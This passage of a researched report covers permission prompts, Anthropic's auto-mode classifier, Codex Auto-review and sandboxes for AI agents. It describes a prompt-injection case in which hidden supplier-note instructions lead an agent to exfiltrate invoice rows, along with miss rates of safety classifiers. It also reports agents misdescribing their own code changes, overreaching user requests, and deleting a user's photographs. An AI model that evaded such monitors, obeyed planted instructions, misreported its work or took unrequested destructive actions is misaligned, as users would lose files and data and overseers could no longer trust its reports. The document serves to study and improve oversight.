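A clear description of an action can still leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

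The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests to approve or deny, for 960 decisions in total. Half the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. Each group of 20 saw one of four prompts:

- a short description of the action
- the description with exact details, such as the file and recipient
- those details with the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done, in order of time
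- the same facts as the third prompt, organized around the consequence

In the invoice case, the fourth prompt quoted the restriction and included a note, with links to the relevant log steps, that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The prompt did not label this a violation, so the person still had to compare the action with the restriction.

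| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first prompt to the fourth. More information accounts for 22.5 of those points and better organization for the other 8.3, because the fourth prompt contained no facts that weren't already in the third.

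The second gain is much less certain. After adjustment it was a reduction of 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, which includes no effect. Better organization did seem to make the information quicker to use, saving about five seconds per decision compared with the log.

The consequence prompt did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 unsafe requests of this kind whether they saw the log or the consequence prompt. The researchers suspect a single statement may be too short to explain such a chain.

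### What the better prompt costs

People took about twice as long with the consequence prompt as with the short description, and found it considerably more work. They also approved fewer legitimate requests, 103 of 120 compared with 110. That drop is small enough to be chance, but part of the apparent improvement in safety could come from people becoming more reluctant to approve anything.

The extra time and mistaken refusals matter more outside the experiment, where harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and people otherwise behave as these volunteers did. Over a thousand requests, switching from the short description to the consequence prompt would give about a 31% chance of preventing a harmful approval. It would also take nearly five more hours and lead to about 58 more refusals of legitimate requests. People would probably stop reading the prompts long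 before the end, which would reduce the benefit.

Detailed prompts therefore make most sense for the few actions that could do serious or permanent damage. Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer whether an action is reversible and letting people reject one action without rejecting the agent's whole approach, neither of which requires explaining every harmless command.

The volunteers also knew their job was to review requests, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Anthropic's 1,053 testers, who were busy with other work and did not expect a dangerous command, missed far more. A clearer prompt can help someone who reads it, but neither of the 2026 experiments shows that it would make a distracted person start reading.

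### Why shell commands are harder to describe

Anyone who reads "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" knows nearly everything that will happen and can remember whether they asked for it. But a useful description of a shell command may depend on what is on the disk, as it did with the Davidovs' photographs, so the software would have to check the disk before writing the description.

Some consequences can't be known in advance. If a command fetches a script from elsewhere, as in the attacks that used shared conversations, anyone describing it honestly could write only that it downloads and runs a program from an unfamiliar source.

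Even with an accurate description, the person still has to decide whether the action is part of the task. Yan's participants could see that a lounge pass was an extra, but someone who asks an agent to repair an app may not know whether the repair requires installing a package, changing a system setting or deleting a folder. The user in the invoice example had also stated a clear restriction, whereas people who ask an agent to tidy a desktop rarely think to tell it to keep their photographs.

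Broad rules also work poorly for shell commands. Yan built software that sorts an agent's tools into categories by their names and descriptions, and tested how well it enforced a "never" rule. It failed to block 14% of the tools in the forbidden category. It also classifies each tool as a whole, and a terminal is a single tool that can delete, send and read almost anything. A rule against deletion would either make the terminal unusable or let some deletions through. Neither option is good, because coding agents delete temporary files all the time.

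Rules about where an agent may make changes are probably easier for ordinary users. Someone can decide that an agent may change only one project folder without understanding any of its commands. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81.3% of practitioners were more willing to grant access with clear limits. However, a sandbox or the file system would have to enforce the limit.

The finding that people refuse harmful requests more often when they have the relevant facts probably applies to shell commands too, but the exact percentages do not. Neither experiment included commands that install software or change system settings, and Hossain and colleagues do not report how many of their volunteers could program.

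### Who writes the description

Ordinary users have to rely on the description of a command, so carefully reading a wrong description may only make them more confident in a bad decision. A description written by the agent can repeat the agent's own mistake or reflect an attacker's hidden instructions, even though the agent is the obvious choice to write it because it has information about the command's purpose.

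*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 code submissions to shared projects by five AI agents and found that 1.7% had descriptions that clearly did not match the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The paper also looked more closely at 432 descriptions that fully or partly mismatched the code. Of these, 45.4% described changes the agent had not made and 22.0% left out significant changes.

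The 1.7% is a rough estimate. In a test against human judgments, the automatic measure detected only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were acceptable. The descriptions were of finished code, so the rate may differ for commands that have not yet run. In a permission prompt, omissions are a greater worry than exaggerated claims, which may only cause disappointment. Someone could lose files by approving a command whose description leaves out a deletion.

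Another possible author is the developer of a tool the agent uses. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which each tool comes with a written description. The model chooses tools from these descriptions without seeing the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used an AI-based checker on 19,200 tools and found a mismatch between description and code in 9.93%. Most often the tool could do less than described, but some tools had undescribed effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. An agent that repeated such a description accurately would still mislead its user.

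A separate model could explain the command instead. In the forum post *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a user of the coding tool Cursor requested an "Explain" button. The reply acknowledged that the approval card showed only why the agent had paused, not what the command did, and suggested pasting the command into a separate chat. This is inconvenient, but it keeps the explanation separate from the agent's conversation.

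The quality of such explanations depends on the command. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) reported in *RACONTEUR* that general-purpose models explained common commands fairly accurately but made mistakes with complicated or unfamiliar ones. Current models are much stronger, so this is weak evidence of their error rate. The pattern is still a problem, because people most need an explanation when a command is unusual.

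*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked a web agent to order food and read in its log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. In a later study with 12 people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

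By contrast, Hossain and colleagues found that people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the consequence prompt than with the log. But their participants always saw correct statements. The researchers call for a test with deliberately wrong or incomplete ones, since a confident summary could encourage the blind trust it is supposed to prevent.

Their design reduces this danger by taking the facts from a record of what the agent did, never from the agent's own account. *NaSh* proposes a related approach for shells, in which software analyzes the generated code and summarizes its effects. YoloFS goes further by holding the changes and listing the files they affect. These methods still need software to put technical facts into words, but they give it better information than the agent's intentions.

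Records can be incomplete too. In a separate test of 120 violations, the monitoring software built by Hossain and colleagues detected 107, missed seven, and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. When the researchers withheld some of the records, it found only 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. Such gaps are likely with shell commands, which can start other programs whose actions are hard to follow. When records are missing, the prompt should state that the command's effect can't be determined, because an ordinary user has no other way to discover the gap.

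## Letting a classifier check commands in place of the user

A better permission prompt helps only if someone reads it. Anthropic's auto mode has a classifier make most permission decisions, so the user usually sees no prompt.

### How auto mode decides

What happens to an action depends first on what kind of action it is. Anthropic describes a fixed order of checks for Claude Code, which comes to roughly this:

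| Proposed action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Matches a rule the user has set | The rule usually decides |
| Only reads files, or edits a file in the project folder | Runs without a check, with a few exceptions such as changes to the agent's own settings |
| Would delete the home folder or another critical location, and Claude Code recognizes this | The user gets a prompt, or Claude Code refuses |
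| Anything else, including most shell commands and internet connections | The classifier decides |

Auto mode keeps narrow standing rules but sets aside the broadest ones, such as permission to run any Python code, because the commands they cover would never reach the classifier.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in September 2026 the classifier still decided whether to allow critical deletions, the ones that would do the most damage. Now, when Claude Code recognizes one, it prompts the person at the terminal instead of relying on a model's judgment, and refuses the command if they don't respond within two minutes.

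The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's actions other than simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the contents because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request.

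However, the classifier may not know what a command will affect. Claude deleted the Davidovs' photographs because it mistook a full folder for an empty one, and a classifier that received only the request and the command could not have checked the folder's contents. It might still have blocked the deletion, since its rules cover irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Anthropic has partly fixed this problem for programmers. Before running a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code now checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

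The list of things to block has dozens of entries, most of them about company systems. The ones most relevant to an ordinary user are downloading code and running it immediately, sending sensitive data elsewhere, and destroying existing files. The classifier is instructed to judge what a command would do, whatever its wording, and to check whether the user authorized that particular action. For example, "Can we fix this?" is treated as a question and doesn't give the agent permission to change anything.

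Users can also set limits in plain words. If a user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent should not upload code, the classifier blocks uploads until the user lifts the restriction. However, the message that set the restriction can get lost in a long session.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, usually just the name of the rule, and should look for a safer way to continue. The user gets a notification and can approve the action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the next action.

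Control returns to the user when the agent keeps proposing actions that the classifier flags as dangerous. The repeated blocks are a useful warning, but they don't help an ordinary user judge the next command. The people in Yan's experiment did no better when an automatic review had picked out the doubtful actions for them.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature on 24 March as an option on the Team plan. By 10 July, all Claude Code users could choose it. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and Anthropic has since extended that default to every plan for people who use Claude Code in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

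Those changes mainly affected programmers. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would start becoming the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on Pro, Max and Team. The new default reaches many people who have never opened a terminal. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company has been making everything Cowork does available from any conversation since September, so someone who thinks of Claude as a chatbot may be using an agent that acts without asking.

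The rollout appeared unfinished in late November, when Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* still described Auto as "rolling out as the default" on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Enterprise customers mostly start in Manual, where Claude asks for approval, and people who last chose Manual keep it. The change came earlier in the Cowork side panel for Chrome. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* already listed automatic approval as the default there.

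The apps also treat old permissions differently. They use connectors, which link Claude to services such as email. If a user has set a connector's tool to "Always allow", auto mode runs the tool without any check unless the connector marks it as destructive. A user who chose that setting months ago to stop the prompts can therefore lose the classifier's check too. A tool marked "Needs approval" can still run without asking the user if the classifier finds nothing risky. Anthropic is gradually adding an "Always ask" setting for people who want a prompt every time.

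### Automatic review in Codex

OpenAI added a similar feature called Auto-review to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox where it can change files only in permitted folders and can't use the internet. Actions within the sandbox run without review. When Codex needs to act outside it, a second agent approves or refuses the request in place of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Auto-review with figures from OpenAI's own use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Without Auto-review, people would have had to answer all 720 requests. The proportions would differ in other settings.

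OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much information the reviewer should get. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the relevant results of earlier commands, and it can inspect files itself, though it rarely does. It could in principle discover that a supposedly empty folder contains files. But it also reads material that an attacker may have written, which Anthropic's classifier is designed to avoid.

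Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of OpenAI's real traffic. It refused 90.3% of the synthetic requests in which an agent overstepped, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. OpenAI warns that Auto-review is not a guarantee, because testers misled it into approving some commands.

### How often Anthropic's classifier is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode when it launched the feature in March. The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. The second reasons more carefully about only the actions the first stage flagged.

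| Test | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Safe action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Attempt missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release an action the first stage blocked but can't block one it let through, so adding it means fewer false alarms and more misses. The trade is understandable, because a system that blocked one safe action in 12 would annoy many people into switching it off.

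The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also leave out overreach that nobody noticed, since each was either refused by an employee or flagged by someone afterwards.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a programmer who wrote "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Such mistakes could particularly affect ordinary users, who are likely to make vague requests because they don't know what steps are involved. An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that auto mode missed far more when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

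Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and added rules about which data the agent may share and where. The classifier should now never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These figures include the attacks Anthropic had seen, but the classifier also improved on a set that Apollo had held back. On that set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

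The 17% at launch, the 11% in the August tester study and Apollo's 7% each come from a different set of dangerous actions. Anthropic's August article does not repeat the launch test, so the three figures don't show steady progress.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a separate evaluation of prompt injection, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models it tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, which has no classifier, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access and no review. The tests left out safeguards built into the companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

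### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a reversible change on the user's own machine, 7 meant damage such as deleting entries from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

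Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, with a severity of at least 7, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Auto mode was still optional and users chose whether to use it, so the comparison was not randomized. Anthropic had told people not to treat auto mode as a substitute for careful review of high-stakes systems. Anyone who followed that advice would have used manual approval when working on a live database. The manual sessions may therefore have had more opportunities for serious damage, even if the approval prompts worked just as well as the classifier.

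The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, including six with serious harm, and the systems flagged all six. If they flagged 100 sessions in total in manual mode but 250 in auto mode, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. Session length could distort the comparison in the other direction, since an agent that works longer without stopping has more chances to do harm.

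Anthropic does not report how many sessions it graded or how often people agreed with the model's scores. The result fits the tester study, which is better evidence because the testers and auto mode judged the same commands.

### A million commands

Some assumed numbers show what these error rates could mean in practice. Suppose agents propose a million commands, 100 of which are dangerous.

| Who checks | Dangerous commands that run | Safe commands blocked |
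|---|---|---|
| People with the testers' 13.6% catch rate | 86 | Not measured |
| Auto mode with an 89% catch rate and 0.4% false alarms | 11 | About 4,000 |

Auto mode would stop 75 more dangerous commands than the people would, but it would also block about 45 safe commands for every dangerous one it blocked. If only ten of the million commands were dangerous, auto mode would miss about one of them and still block about 4,000 safe commands.

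The catch rates are for clearly dangerous commands planted in a coding study, while the false-alarm rate comes from Anthropic employees' ordinary work at launch. With the 17% miss rate from launch, auto mode would let through 17 of the 100 dangerous commands instead of 11.

Four thousand false alarms may be less of a nuisance than they sound, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task without involving the user. By comparison, people refuse 3% of prompts in everyday use, which would be about 30,000 in a million, though many of those refusals have nothing to do with danger. But nearly all the classifier's blocks would be mistaken, so a user who checks them may learn to approve whatever it has stopped.

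A high number of blocks is also poor evidence that the classifier is protecting users. The payroll software company Gusto found that it blocked at least one command in roughly 10% of sessions, which Anthropic presents as a sign of real protection. But at the classifier's false alarm rate at launch, a session of 26 safe commands would have about the same chance of at least one block.

### What the user gains and gives up

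Auto mode relieves people of a task that even Anthropic's paid testers did badly. It also saves time. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, often runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them only when necessary.

Users rely on a check they mostly can't inspect. Anthropic lets anyone print the classifier's rules, and OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy, but an ordinary user would struggle to understand either. Reading the rules also wouldn't show how the model will apply them to a particular command. Users are notified when the classifier blocks a command by mistake but not when it misses a dangerous one, so someone could use auto mode for months without knowing whether it had protected them or nothing dangerous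 had come up. The agent and the classifier are also both Claude models, so they might miss some of the same dangers.

The programmers Vorwerck interviewed don't rely on auto mode for everything. Chad Kunsman of Gusto goes back to checking each action when he works on live company systems. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Zhou reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and Evan Magnussen of the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

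Anthropic similarly advises users of its apps to stay close or switch to Manual when money, messages or important files are at stake. This makes sense for an email or a payment, because the user can read the message or the amount. It makes less sense for shell commands, because ordinary users can't judge well whether to approve them. These users are probably better off with auto mode for commands and manual approval for actions they can understand.

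None of this protects someone who copies a command from a chatbot and pastes it into Terminal, because the agent's classifier never receives it.

### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox can limit the damage from dangerous commands that a classifier misses. If 11 of 100 get past auto mode, a sandbox can still keep them away from files outside the permitted folders. Claude Code uses the two together. Commands in its sandbox have no internet access by default, so the agent has to list the addresses a command needs. The classifier reviews the list along with the command, and its approval covers only that command.

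Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability and some tasks need access to the internet or other parts of the computer. Claude Code's sandbox is a separate setting that ordinary users may never find. The agent can also ask to retry a command outside the sandbox unless the user turns on a stricter mode.

Cowork now runs code and shell commands in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, which users don't have to set up themselves, so a bad command there can't directly wipe the user's computer. But Claude can still change files in any folder the user has connected and act through connected accounts. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* advises people to connect only the folders a task needs and to keep financial records, passwords and personal documents out of them. That advice would not have saved the Davidovs'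 photographs, though, because they were on the desktop that Claude was supposed to tidy. To protect files that a task requires Claude to change, the user still depends on the classifier, Cowork's request for permission before a permanent deletion, and a backup Claude can't reach.
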